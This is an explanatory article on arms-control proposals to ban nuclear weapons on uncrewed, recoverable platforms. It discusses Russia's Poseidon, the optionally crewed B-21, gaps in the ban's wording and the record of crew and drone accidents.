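# Proposals to ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms

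## What is a nuclear-armed uncrewed platform, and do any exist?

A nuclear-armed uncrewed platform is an uncrewed submarine, aircraft or other vehicle that carries nuclear weapons and can return to base without having used them. A drone bomber carrying nuclear bombs would be a clear example. Some arms-control analysts want nuclear-armed states to agree never to put nuclear weapons on such vehicles. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre, Alexander Velez-Green and colleagues developed this proposal, largely in work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They were responding to Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone, and to American plans for a bomber that can fly without a crew.

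As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state has such a platform in service. The closest is Poseidon, which Russia has tested but not deployed. It is unclear whether Poseidon is an uncrewed submarine or a very large torpedo.

### Platforms, delivery vehicles and crews

Nuclear weapons have always travelled the last part of the way to their targets without a crew. Bombs fall, and missiles and torpedoes steer themselves. People have been in whatever releases the weapon, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls the launch platform. This can be a submarine, an aircraft, a missile base with its control centre, or a truck that carries and fires a missile. The delivery vehicle is the bomb, missile or torpedo that carries the warhead from the platform to the target. CNAS texts often use "uninhabited" instead of "uncrewed" for a platform with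 no one aboard.

Under Horowitz and colleagues' definition, delivery vehicles are "not intended to be recoverable". A recoverable vehicle can go out armed and come back, so a government can send it on patrol before anyone has decided to strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) base their case for a ban on this difference. Ordering the launch of a nuclear missile means ordering a nuclear attack, they argue, but someone who sends out a nuclear-armed drone may only be sending a signal or moving a weapon into position for a later decision. However, Horowitz and colleagues point out in a footnote that some delivery vehicles might loiter while they wait for permission to strike, in which case launching them would not mean that an attack was under way.

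Three other terms recur in the debate. Nuclear surety covers the safeguards against accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Horowitz and colleagues use positive control to mean human control over nuclear targeting and the start of a strike. Specialists in nuclear command usually use it to mean the assurance that weapons will work when ordered, and call the prevention of unauthorised use negative control. The crew of a bomber or a missile submarine help with both surety and control because they are physically with the weapon. Depp and Scharre argue that surety depends on people keeping direct, physical control of a nuclear weapon until someone decides to strike. Second strike is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and it is the main reason a government might want uncrewed platforms. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most doubt their ability to retaliate to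 be the most willing to accept the risks of automation.

An uncrewed platform has nobody aboard, but a person may still control it. A pilot on the ground can fly a drone over a radio link and make every decision, or onboard software can fly it. Horowitz and colleagues call autonomy supervised when a person watches the machine perform its tasks, and full when the machine performs them for a time without supervision. The level of autonomy can change during a flight, since a remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link has only its software to rely on. Because uncrewed platforms can be under human control, a ban on them differs from the better-known pledge that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. A drone bomber that released its nuclear bombs only on a human order would comply with the pledge but violate the ban.

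### Poseidon

The weapon came to public notice in November 2015, when Russian state television showed a meeting between Vladimir Putin and senior officers. The footage included a page describing Status-6, a giant nuclear torpedo meant to contaminate an enemy's coast with radiation. The Kremlin called the disclosure a mistake, though many outside analysts suspected a deliberate leak. The US Defense Department listed the weapon in its Nuclear Posture Review of early 2018 as an "undersea autonomous torpedo", and Putin confirmed its existence in his annual address to parliament on 1 March 2018. It was one of six new systems he described that day, Cooper notes in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, along with a heavy intercontinental missile and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Putin presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences, which cannot intercept a weapon that travels under water.

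According to Interfax's *Russia designs 'fantastic' unmanned subs*, Putin said that the vehicles could dive deep, cross between continents and travel much faster than submarines, torpedoes or the best surface ships. He called them quiet, manoeuvrable and invulnerable. He said they could carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and that their targets would include aircraft carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure. He also said that the engine was a hundred times smaller than the power unit of a modern nuclear submarine, yet more powerful, and that it reached full power two hundred times faster. By his account, a long series of engine tests had ended in December 2017.

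Observers have never agreed on what to call the weapon. Interfax's English report uses the term "unmanned submarines". *Russia Officially Unveils Two New Nuclear Weapons* (Shaikh 2018) describes a torpedo launched from a submarine, while Cooper calls it an undersea drone. In July 2026, Putin called it in essence an uncrewed underwater vehicle. The name matters because a torpedo is a delivery vehicle, whereas an uncrewed submarine may be a platform and so may fall under a ban.

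Nearly all the published performance figures for Poseidon are Russian claims or repeat them. In October 2026 the newspaper Izvestia marked the anniversary of a Poseidon test with Горбунов's *Под шум боя* (2026). The same day, a Chinese news site relayed the newspaper's interviews with Russian analysts in 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), which gives a length of about 20 metres, a diameter of up to 2 metres and a speed of 60 to 70 knots, or 110 to 130 kilometres an hour. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026), by the Norwegian journalist Thomas Nilsen, reports that the weapon is 24 metres long and is said to have a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. The range and depth figures were already on the page that Russian television showed in 2015, so their repetition since then adds little support.

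The warhead is the least certain part, and Russia has published no official yield. Early Russian press reports gave a yield of up to 100 megatons, several thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In 2018 the state news agency TASS quoted a defence-industry source who put it at up to 2 megatons, which would still be more than most warheads in service today.

The naval analyst H. I. Sutton, cited by Horowitz and colleagues, disputes that Poseidon would be particularly quiet. He also doubts a Russian report that it might use artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces, and expects it to have simple, reliable software and follow a fairly direct route. The Russian case for stealth has also become more modest. 凤凰网 reports that Dmitry Boltenkov, one of the analysts in Izvestia's article, argued that Poseidon would be hard to find because it could wait motionless in the ocean and start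 up when signalled. If that is right, Poseidon could spend a long period at sea, armed and alone, before anyone ordered an attack. No published evidence shows that Russia has tried this, and Boltenkov was describing a capability rather than a plan Russia had adopted.

Russia intends crewed submarines to carry Poseidon in service, though surface vessels have also taken it to sea for tests. Two such submarines are afloat, and only *Belgorod* has reportedly carried the weapon so far:

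- *Belgorod*, a converted cruise-missile submarine about 184 metres long, entered service in 2022. It has carried Poseidon into Arctic waters for tests and also does deep-sea research and special operations.
- *Khabarovsk* is the first submarine that Russia designed for the weapon. Work on it began in 2014, and the navy originally expected it in 2020. The Sevmash shipyard launched it in November 2025. It reportedly has room for six Poseidons.

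Nilsen reports that *Khabarovsk* first put to sea on 17 August 2026. Nilsen relied on Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. *Khabarovsk* is to join the Pacific Fleet, which is building a dedicated base for the weapon. A sister ship, *Orenburg*, has been under construction since 2025. Russia plans a third, but it is not known whether work on it has started.

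The most important test so far took place in late October 2025. Putin said afterwards that for the first time the navy had launched Poseidon from a submarine and then started the vehicle's reactor, which ran for an unspecified period. He did not say how far or how fast it travelled. Even if his account is accurate, the test showed that the launch and the reactor worked, but not that Poseidon can cross an ocean.

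Some reports in 2026 claimed that Poseidon was already on combat duty. The Russian translation site ИноСМИ did so in the headline of *Россия достала козырь* (2026), its version of an article from Military Watch Magazine. The article's evidence was a statement by Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, the head of the Russian navy, that the fleet already had a submarine able to carry Poseidon. That is true of *Belgorod*, but it doesn't show that Poseidon itself is in service. Putin was more exact on 26 July 2026, when he told sailors in St Petersburg that Poseidon was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards completing it and placing it on duty, as РИА Новости reported in *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). The analysts in Izvestia's article expected the navy to receive *Khabarovsk* within a year or two and the first Poseidons to begin combat duty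 before 2030. The programme has missed earlier dates, so that forecast deserves some caution.

Sutton also reports that Russia has developed a Poseidon launcher that sits on the seabed, and Horowitz and colleagues mention it among possible uncrewed launch platforms. With such a launcher, no crewed submarine would be needed at release, so nobody would be near the weapon. But the claim rests on open-source analysis from 2019, and none of the accounts of the 2025 and 2026 trials mentions a seabed launch.

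### Bombers that could fly without a crew

The B-21 Raider, the new American stealth bomber, made the question practical for the United States. It will carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the contract called for an "optionally manned" aircraft, meaning one that can fly with or without people aboard. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* traces this formal requirement to a 2015 Pentagon inspector general's report, which lists the ability to perform crewed and uncrewed operations.

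An aircraft that can fly without a crew might still need one for nuclear missions, and Air Force officers have long been cool towards flying nuclear weapons uncrewed. The service's 2013 planning document for drones, *RPA Vector* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft), briefly addressed nuclear strike by such aircraft. In a passage quoted by Horowitz and colleagues, it said that this "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even with safeguards the Air Force might not consider it. The passage expresses doubt about feasibility and a hint of reluctance, but falls well short of a prohibition. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, an earlier head of Global Strike Command, which runs the nuclear bombers, told reporters that he had seen no good argument for an uncrewed bomber in a global strike mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but added that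 he was not particularly attached to either answer.

Supporters of a ban most often quote a remark made in September 2016 by General Robin Rand, Kowalski's successor but one: "If you had to pin me down, I like the man in the loop," especially given the bomber's nuclear role. *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016), which reported the remark, also quotes Randall Walden, whose office managed the programme. Walden treated uncrewed flight as a stated requirement and only its timing as undecided. FlightGlobal likewise reported Rand's words as a personal preference and quoted his concession that the aircraft "could be optionally manned". Depp and Scharre go too far when they paraphrase Rand as saying that the B-21 would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons. They are right, however, that his view was not official policy, and they want the Pentagon to make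 it so.

The B-21 is a crewed nuclear bomber, but the U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes it as "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". The United States has announced no plan to fly it uncrewed with nuclear weapons. The Air Force's most recent decision on the crew, on 9 July 2026, confirmed that it will have two pilots, according to D'Urso's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026). This ended a debate over a proposal by General Thomas Bussiere, a former head of Global Strike Command, to replace one pilot with a weapons officer. Flying without a crew was not among the options under discussion.

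Russia's equivalent is more distant. In 2012 a lieutenant general in the Russian air force said that the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s, according to a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti that Horowitz and colleagues cite. The forecast shows that at least one senior officer was willing to consider the idea, but it is weak evidence of a programme because a date nearly thirty years away doesn't commit anyone to building the aircraft.

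### North Korea and China

North Korea's claims about such weapons are the most explicit after Russia's. In March 2023 its state media announced tests of an underwater drone called Haeil ("tsunami"), which had supposedly cruised for more than 59 hours before detonating a test warhead. State media said the drone could be launched from any coast or port or towed by a surface ship, and was meant to destroy ships and harbours with a radioactive wave. Photographs released that month showed a compact warhead beside posters that paired it with several weapons, including Haeil. North Korea has announced further tests since, including one in January 2024.

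All of this is good evidence that North Korea wants others to believe it has a nuclear-armed Haeil, but much weaker evidence that it has one that works. South Korea's military judged the early claims exaggerated and possibly false, and no outside observer has confirmed that a live nuclear warhead fits the vehicle. Haeil also appears to be a one-way weapon, which would make it a slow torpedo by the definitions above. Horowitz and colleagues mention a separate report suggesting that North Korea might use aerial drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea. That would be a radiological weapon, with no nuclear explosion.

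There is even less evidence that China has a nuclear-armed uncrewed platform. Its navy has displayed large uncrewed submarines at military parades, including the HSU-001 in 2019 and bigger types in September 2025. Some commentators have compared the newer ones to Poseidon in size and shape, but China has not publicly given any of these submarines a nuclear role. Size alone is weak evidence of one, because mines, sensors and conventional torpedoes also need room, and the United States is also developing large uncrewed undersea vehicles that could carry weapons. These vehicles show that hulls big enough for a nuclear weapon are no longer hard to obtain, so outsiders would have to learn what was inside one to know whether it was nuclear-armed.

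## What would the proposed ban forbid, and would it cover Poseidon?

The ban would forbid states from putting nuclear weapons on any vehicle that carries no crew and can return to base. It would cover an uncrewed bomber or missile submarine, but not a missile, bomb or torpedo. Poseidon is a borderline case, but the fullest wording so far, which Horowitz and Scharre published in 2021, would probably not cover it, because there is no public evidence that an armed Poseidon could return after a submarine released it.

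### How the proposal developed

Proposals for a ban began with bombers. In CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), which introduces a longer article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Velez-Green argued that militaries should automate many things, but not nuclear bombers. Velez-Green was responding to a report that Russia had begun work on a hypersonic bomber able to launch nuclear strikes from space. Unnamed officials had told the news outlet Pravda that it would have an uncrewed version. Nobody had confirmed this, but Velez-Green noted that a Russian general had already raised the idea in 2012.

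Scharre and colleagues returned to the subject in CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017), a paper advising the first Trump administration. By then more than 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them. The team recommended that the Pentagon examine what nuclear drone bombers would mean for the United States, according to Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*. Scharre told the magazine that American defence circles had given the idea little attention because they thought it crazy. Other countries might judge it differently, he said, since many nuclear-armed states can't build a long-range bomber that would survive enemy air defences. He said North Korea, Pakistan and India were in a very different position from the United States.

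In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues extended the discussion to the sea and distinguished launch platforms from delivery vehicles. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre, sets out the ban. Nuclear-armed states would agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, fighters or bombers, which no state was then doing as far as Horowitz and Scharre knew. The ban would apply whether a person steered the vehicle remotely or software did. Horowitz and Scharre said that they were not advocating any of the measures in the report, which they presented as "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination".

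In January 2024, Depp and Scharre recommended that the United States seek international agreement to ban nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles, starting with a declaration of its own. The Defense Department would formally rule out nuclear weapons on "two-way, recoverable uncrewed platforms", a category that for them includes both bombers and undersea vehicles. They thought this would also guide the armed services and weapons developers as the Pentagon fields larger uncrewed vehicles.

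Horowitz's newest proposal, made with Schwartz in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), is a legally binding agreement among nuclear-armed states against automated nuclear launch. It would not rule out a drone bomber under human control. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) welcomes the joint American and Chinese statement of November 2024, which is also a promise about human decisions, as a valuable first step. None of the national pledges listed in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) requires a crew. The Diplomat still raised the subject of uncrewed nuclear weapons in April 2026, in an article headlined "The US and China Need to Talk About Unmanned Nukes".

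### Treaty, joint statement or declaration

In the 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre set out several forms a commitment could take. The most demanding is a treaty with some means of verification. Governments could instead issue a joint statement of principles or a code of conduct without legal force. A government could also act alone, through anything from a senior officer's remark to a formal policy. Horowitz and Scharre cite General Rand's stated preference for a "man in the loop" on the B-21 as an example of an informal statement.

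These forms differ in how easily a government could back out. An officer's remark binds nobody, and a new administration can drop a policy, but only Congress can repeal an American law. Depp and Scharre see that as an advantage of writing the human-control pledge into law, and Congress could also pass a law on crews. They cite the American renunciation of anti-satellite weapons that create debris as a precedent for a unilateral declaration. The precedent is narrower than they suggest, because the 2022 pledge ruled out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles but let the United States keep the weapons.

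A treaty is the least likely form of ban at present. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, expresses doubt that Cold War-style arms control can work among three nuclear peers. The centre has started a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Washington and Beijing might both accept.

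Horowitz and Scharre describe their ban as a confidence-building measure, which they treat as separate from arms control. The 2021 CNAS report defines confidence-building measures as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended war. A standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. Arms control means agreeing to forgo the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons.

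Read literally, that definition of arms control includes the ban, since states would be agreeing not to field a type of weapon. The two authors give two reasons for their label. The first is that no state has such platforms, so the promise would restrict future uses of AI without taking away anything that exists. The second is that states could reverse the promise if they came to think the platforms both necessary and safe. But reversibility doesn't distinguish the categories well, because the authors' own examples of commitments that governments later revisited, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, are both arms control.

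The label better describes how little the ban would require of its members. A government that wants crews on its nuclear platforms for its own reasons can promise to keep them there without checking what its rivals do. Horowitz and Scharre make this point about limits on AI in nuclear operations generally, and it is why a unilateral declaration could be worth making. The point would be harder to apply to a state that already had an uncrewed platform and wanted to keep it.

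### Which weapons the 2021 wording covers

A weapon system falls under the 2021 wording if it is a launch platform with a nuclear weapon, has nobody aboard and is recoverable. Applied to six cases, the wording gives these results:

| Case | Forbidden? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B-21 carrying nuclear bombs with nobody aboard | Yes | The aircraft can return with its bombs |
| Ballistic missile | No | It makes a one-way trip |
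| Cruise missile that can loiter | No | It does not come back, however long it waits |
| Uncrewed submarine carrying nuclear missiles | Yes | The submarine can return, even though its missiles cannot |
| Seabed launcher | Unclear | It has no crew, but it does not travel |
| Poseidon | Probably not | There is no public evidence that it can return armed |

The rule would forbid flying the B-21 with nuclear weapons and no crew, but it would not restrict the aircraft's design. The United States could keep a B-21 that is able to fly without a crew, and could use it that way with conventional weapons. It could also fly the same aircraft with nuclear weapons if a crew were on board. The 2021 text sets no minimum crew size, so one pilot would be enough.

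The rule would also forbid an uncrewed B-21 from taking off to carry out a nuclear strike that the president had already ordered. On such a flight, the aircraft would do much the same job as a cruise missile. Depp and Scharre treat recoverable vehicles differently mainly because a government can send them out before deciding to attack, and that reason would not apply here. There is still a practical reason to ban these flights. If the rule allowed them, the legality of flying the same aircraft with the same bombs would depend on an order that other countries could not see.

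A loitering cruise missile presents the opposite problem. The 2021 wording exempts one-way delivery vehicles without mentioning loitering, yet a government could launch such a missile, let it circle and decide later whether to strike, which is the situation that worries Depp and Scharre. Horowitz and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that such weapons were possible. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, may be the most relevant example, since its reactor could in principle keep it in the air for a very long time.

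It is unclear whether the ban would cover a seabed launcher, because the definitions differ. The 2019 definition of a launch platform includes missile bases, so it would seem to include a launcher on the seabed. The 2021 text restricts only "two-way" platforms, and a fixed launcher makes no journey, though a ship might be able to retrieve it. A seabed launcher also resembles a missile silo on land, whose crew sits in a control centre some distance away, and the CNAS proposal would not ban silos. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, to which the United States, Russia and China all belong, fills part of this gap by prohibiting nuclear weapons and their launchers on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone.

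Other ambiguities would matter more in a treaty than in a think-tank paper. Horowitz and Scharre list submarines, fighters and bombers as what states would give up, but a few lines later their examples of recoverable platforms include the trucks that carry and launch missiles. The ban therefore seems to cover driverless missile trucks, though they never say so. Elsewhere in the CNAS report, they describe the measure as keeping people aboard "any recoverable delivery vehicles". That phrase nearly contradicts the 2019 definition, under which a delivery vehicle is something its owner does not intend to recover.

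### Is Poseidon a platform?

The analysts behind the proposed ban have classified Poseidon in different ways. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues called it a delivery vehicle. In the 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre cited it as a sign that Russia might want uncrewed platforms, but added in an endnote that the details were "murky" and that it "could constitute" a platform, depending on its design and intended use. In 2024 Depp and Scharre treated it as an uncrewed platform that Russia could in principle send on patrol, though they said Russia's plans for it were unclear. Schwartz and Horowitz included underwater drones in a list of new Russian "delivery systems", which is closer to the 2019 view.

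The 2019 and 2021 texts probably differ because they address different questions. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change, since both rely on largely the same sources about the weapon. The 2019 definition depends on whether a vehicle is supposed to come back. Depp and Scharre ask whether a government could send it to sea before deciding to use it.

For a bomber, the two questions have the same answer. It can wait in the air, turn round when its commanders recall it, and land with its weapons. The first texts in this debate were about bombers, which may be why their authors saw no need to separate these abilities. An underwater vehicle could have one without the others:

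- **Waiting.** If Boltenkov is right, Poseidon could lie motionless at sea until it received a signal.
- **Recall.** Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether Russia could call off an attack after launch. A recall order would have plenty of time to arrive, since by their estimate a Poseidon travelling at 70 knots would need about 57 hours to get from the Barents Sea to New York. But radio works badly under water.
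- **Recovery.** Even if Russia could stop a Poseidon, it might not be able to bring it home with its warhead. A vehicle that shut down or sank on command would be recallable but not recoverable.

Under the 2021 wording, whether the ban covers a platform depends only on whether it is meant to be recovered. Russia could therefore accept the ban, leave armed Poseidons on the ocean floor for months and argue that it was complying because they were one-way weapons. This is the most serious gap, since nuclear weapons would be at sea without a crew before anyone had decided to use them.

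### Wordings that would include Poseidon

The surest way to cover Poseidon is to name it in the ban, or to ban all nuclear-armed underwater vehicles above a certain range, which would exclude ordinary torpedoes. Russia could not then avoid the ban by calling Poseidon a torpedo. But it would have to give up a weapon that it has spent years on and says is in the final stages of development. Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that a ban should be easier to agree on while nobody had deployed the weapons. A ban that named Poseidon would lose much of that advantage.

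Replacing "recoverable" with "recallable" would work less well. The ban would then cover Poseidon only if Russia could recall it, so a state could avoid the ban by building a weapon that it could not recall after launch.

A third approach would require states to keep people in direct physical control of every nuclear weapon until an authorised person had ordered a strike. Depp and Scharre state this principle as a condition of nuclear safety, but they don't use it to define the ban. The rule would forbid a Poseidon waiting alone at sea, a loitering cruise missile and a drone bomber on patrol. Russia could still keep Poseidon and fire it from a crewed submarine once its leaders had ordered an attack. The drafters would have to define physical control loosely enough to allow missile silos, and that could reopen the question of whether the ban covers seabed launchers.

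The custody rule comes closest to the proposal's purpose. Its weakness is that it restricts a state's conduct with a weapon, and outsiders can observe that conduct less easily than the weapon's existence.

### Weber's wider ban

A broader ban could make Poseidon's classification irrelevant. In *Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missiles Should be Banned* (May 2018), Andrew Weber proposed that states cap and then eliminate all nuclear-armed cruise missiles, whatever their range. Weber was assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama. He traces the idea to a Norwegian defence official who suggested it at a NATO meeting in 2010. In 2015 he and William Perry, a former defence secretary, publicly urged Obama to cancel a new American nuclear cruise missile and lead a global effort against such weapons.

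Weber mainly objects that a country cannot tell whether an approaching cruise missile is nuclear or conventional, and so might wrongly conclude it is under nuclear attack. He also argues that these missiles are very hard to detect and well suited to a surprise strike on an enemy's leadership and command centres. A B-52 bomber can carry up to twenty, so thirty bombers could launch six hundred at once. The missiles cannot be recalled, and one that misses its target may land intact with a warhead that someone else could retrieve.

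Weber adds "nuclear drones", including Russia's undersea drone, in a single sentence, without defining them or giving separate reasons. The term seems to cover both Poseidon and a drone bomber, so it is broader than the CNAS wording. But his arguments don't all apply equally well to drones. Poseidon could cause confusion between nuclear and conventional weapons, since Putin has said it can carry either kind of warhead. The worry about a surprise attack on command centres is less convincing for Poseidon, because a torpedo can reach only targets at sea or on the coast. A drone bomber might be recallable, so Weber's complaint that cruise missiles can't be called back would not apply to it in the same way.

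The CNAS ban would not require any state to dismantle a weapon now in service, whereas Weber's would have Russia, the United States and France give up missiles they already have. Weber thought his plan would appeal to China because it had no nuclear cruise missiles deployed in 2018. He believed that France would not replace its nuclear cruise missiles if Russia agreed to eliminate its own. As a next step, he suggested a meeting of ten to fifteen countries, including at least one with nuclear weapons if possible. They would make a political pledge to work towards eliminating nuclear-armed cruise missiles and drones, and experts would work out how to verify the elimination.

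## Is a nuclear weapon more dangerous with no crew aboard?

A nuclear weapon is probably more dangerous with no crew aboard if it goes on patrol before anyone has decided to use it. Its owner then depends on a radio link and onboard software to keep control of it, and both have failed on American drones. The history of crewed bombers only partly supports this argument, because crews sometimes chose where the weapons came down but did not stop aircraft from crashing with them aboard. The military case for uncrewed platforms is also serious, especially for a state that fears an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike.

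### Control during a patrol

An intercontinental missile flies without a crew for only about half an hour, and only after a leader has ordered an attack. An armed drone could patrol for days before any such order. A bomber crew that loses radio contact can still hold its fire and fly home. Horowitz and colleagues argue that with nobody aboard, leaders would in effect have delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to some combination of the communications link and the onboard automation.

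That claim is too strong for a carefully designed drone. Engineers could lock its weapons until a coded order arrived, as they already do with American nuclear bombs, so it could not attack while out of contact. The claim is right about a drone programmed to strike on its own after losing contact, but such a drone would also break the human-control pledge.

Even a locked weapon could cause a crisis if it came down in the wrong country or flew towards an adversary's border. The adversary would have to guess whether anyone had sent it there. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, argues more generally that when an automated system goes wrong, outsiders may struggle to tell whether what happened was planned.

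The usual safeguard is to program a drone to fly home when it loses its communications link, but the drone did not return in either of the two cases that Depp and Scharre cite.

In late 2011 American operators lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone, and Iran obtained it. *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011) quoted officials who said it had been on a CIA mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Iran boasted that it had brought the aircraft down, while American officials privately blamed a malfunction. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* noted that the drone had an automatic return feature. The feature's failure pointed to a software or mechanical fault. Whether Iran brought the drone down or it malfunctioned, the same event would be worrying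 with a nuclear-armed drone.

The second drone was a Shadow, a small Army reconnaissance aircraft that soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona lost on 31 January 2017. It failed to return automatically and flew for more than five hours, according to Flying, before hitting a tree 632 miles away in the mountains west of Denver. The Army searched the area around the fort and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated there, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. A hiker found it more than a week later.

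Fortune (2017) gives the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles, but the aircraft can stay up for eight or nine hours. The 77 miles is probably the reach of its control link, so a Shadow can fly well beyond the point where its operators can direct it. Scharre remarked in The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017) that a soldier who got lost at Fort Huachuca would not keep walking until he reached Colorado.

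Neither aircraft met the standards a nuclear weapon would require. A nuclear-armed drone would presumably have several independent links and better tracking, so these cases are poor evidence of how often one would go missing. But they suggest that the return program is a weak backup, because the fault that cuts the link may also disable the program.

Hacking is harder to assess because there is no confirmed case to study, unless Iran's account of the RQ-170 is true. Horowitz and colleagues point out that attackers could use the communications link or plant malicious code through the software ground staff use for maintenance. A crew could shut down a compromised system by hand. Cutting the link during flight would close one route to hackers, but it would also make recall impossible. In the worst case, which Horowitz and colleagues consider less likely, a third party could take over one state's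 drone and use it to attack another, starting a war between the two states.

People aboard can also help with ordinary software faults. Horowitz and colleagues mention eight F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications in 2007 when they crossed the international date line. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their refuelling aircraft.

### What bomber crews did and did not prevent

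The United States flew nuclear weapons on crewed bombers for decades. The Department of Defense's 1981 list, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, describes 32 accidents, 21 of which involved bombers. The list leaves out other countries' accidents, as Unredacted (2013) notes, and many lesser American incidents. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

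In several cases the crew clearly reduced the danger:

- **February 1950.** A B-36 had to shut down three engines in icy weather off British Columbia. Its crew flew out over the Pacific, dropped the bomb, turned back over an island and bailed out.
- **February 1958.** A B-47 collided with a fighter near Savannah, Georgia. After three attempts to land, the crew dropped the bomb into coastal waters, because a crash could have set off its conventional explosive at the air base. Searchers never found it.
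- **March 1961.** A B-52 ran out of fuel over California. Its commander stayed aboard after the others had bailed out and steered the aircraft away from a populated area.

A remote pilot with a working link could have made the same choices, and software could probably make some of them.

Crews could do nothing about other accidents. In 1961 a B-52's wing failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell as the aircraft broke up. In 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its bombs exploded and scattered radioactive material.

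Crews also caused accidents. A bomb fell out of a B-36 near Albuquerque in May 1957 while someone was removing a locking pin from the release mechanism. Later accounts of the 1968 crash near Thule, in Greenland, trace the fire aboard to seat cushions that a crew member had stowed by a heating vent. Crews may also not know what they are carrying. In August 2007 a B-52 crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without realising that the warheads were real.

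None of the listed accidents produced even a partial nuclear explosion, mostly because of how the weapons were designed. Early bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, which crews usually left out, and later bombs had built-in safety devices. Those devices would work just as well on a drone, but the capsule needed someone to insert it.

None of the armed, crewed bombers on the list strayed as the Shadow did. The nearest case is a B-47 that disappeared over the Mediterranean in March 1956 with two nuclear capsules aboard. The record gives some support to the narrow claim that a crew makes a nuclear weapon less likely to end up somewhere its owner did not send it. But we can't compare it with an uncrewed record, because nobody is known to have sent nuclear-armed drones on patrol.

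The strongest lesson may be that patrols are themselves a source of risk. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968. The Department of Defense attributes this to the accidents, the rising cost and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. American bombers no longer fly with live nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents*. The main advantage of uncrewed aircraft is that they can patrol for longer. A drone exactly as safe per hour as a B-52 would still have more accidents if it spent more hours in the air.

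### Poseidon's journey time

Poseidon poses a further problem because it could take days to reach its target. Horowitz and colleagues calculated how long it would take to reach New York from three places at its reported top speed of 70 knots (nautical miles an hour). The 2,900 nautical miles from the Denmark Strait, for example, would take about 41 hours. Poseidon might go more slowly to make less noise, so the last column repeats the calculation for 30 knots.

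| Starting point | Distance in nautical miles | Time at 70 knots | Time at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 11 hours | 25 hours |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 41 hours | 97 hours |
| Bear Island, Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 hours | 133 hours |

Suppose Russia launched a Poseidon from near Bear Island and agreed to a ceasefire 24 hours later. Travelling at 70 knots, a weapon that nobody could recall would reach New York about a day and a half after the ceasefire, or four and a half days after it at 30 knots. Moscow could warn Washington and hope that the US Navy found the weapon in time, or it could say nothing and let the attack restart the war. Launching from near Bermuda would shorten the weapon's journey, but the submarine carrying it would have to get much closer to American defences.

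A recall link would help, but it would be unreliable under water and would create new risks. Very low radio frequencies reach some way below the surface, but they carry little information, and a submerged vehicle could not easily reply. Russia might therefore order a recall without learning whether it had worked. An enemy who forged the order could stop a real attack, which gives Russia a reason to make recall difficult or leave it out. Horowitz and colleagues warn that if the link also accepted other commands, it would expose Poseidon to malfunctions and outside interference that might lead to escalation.

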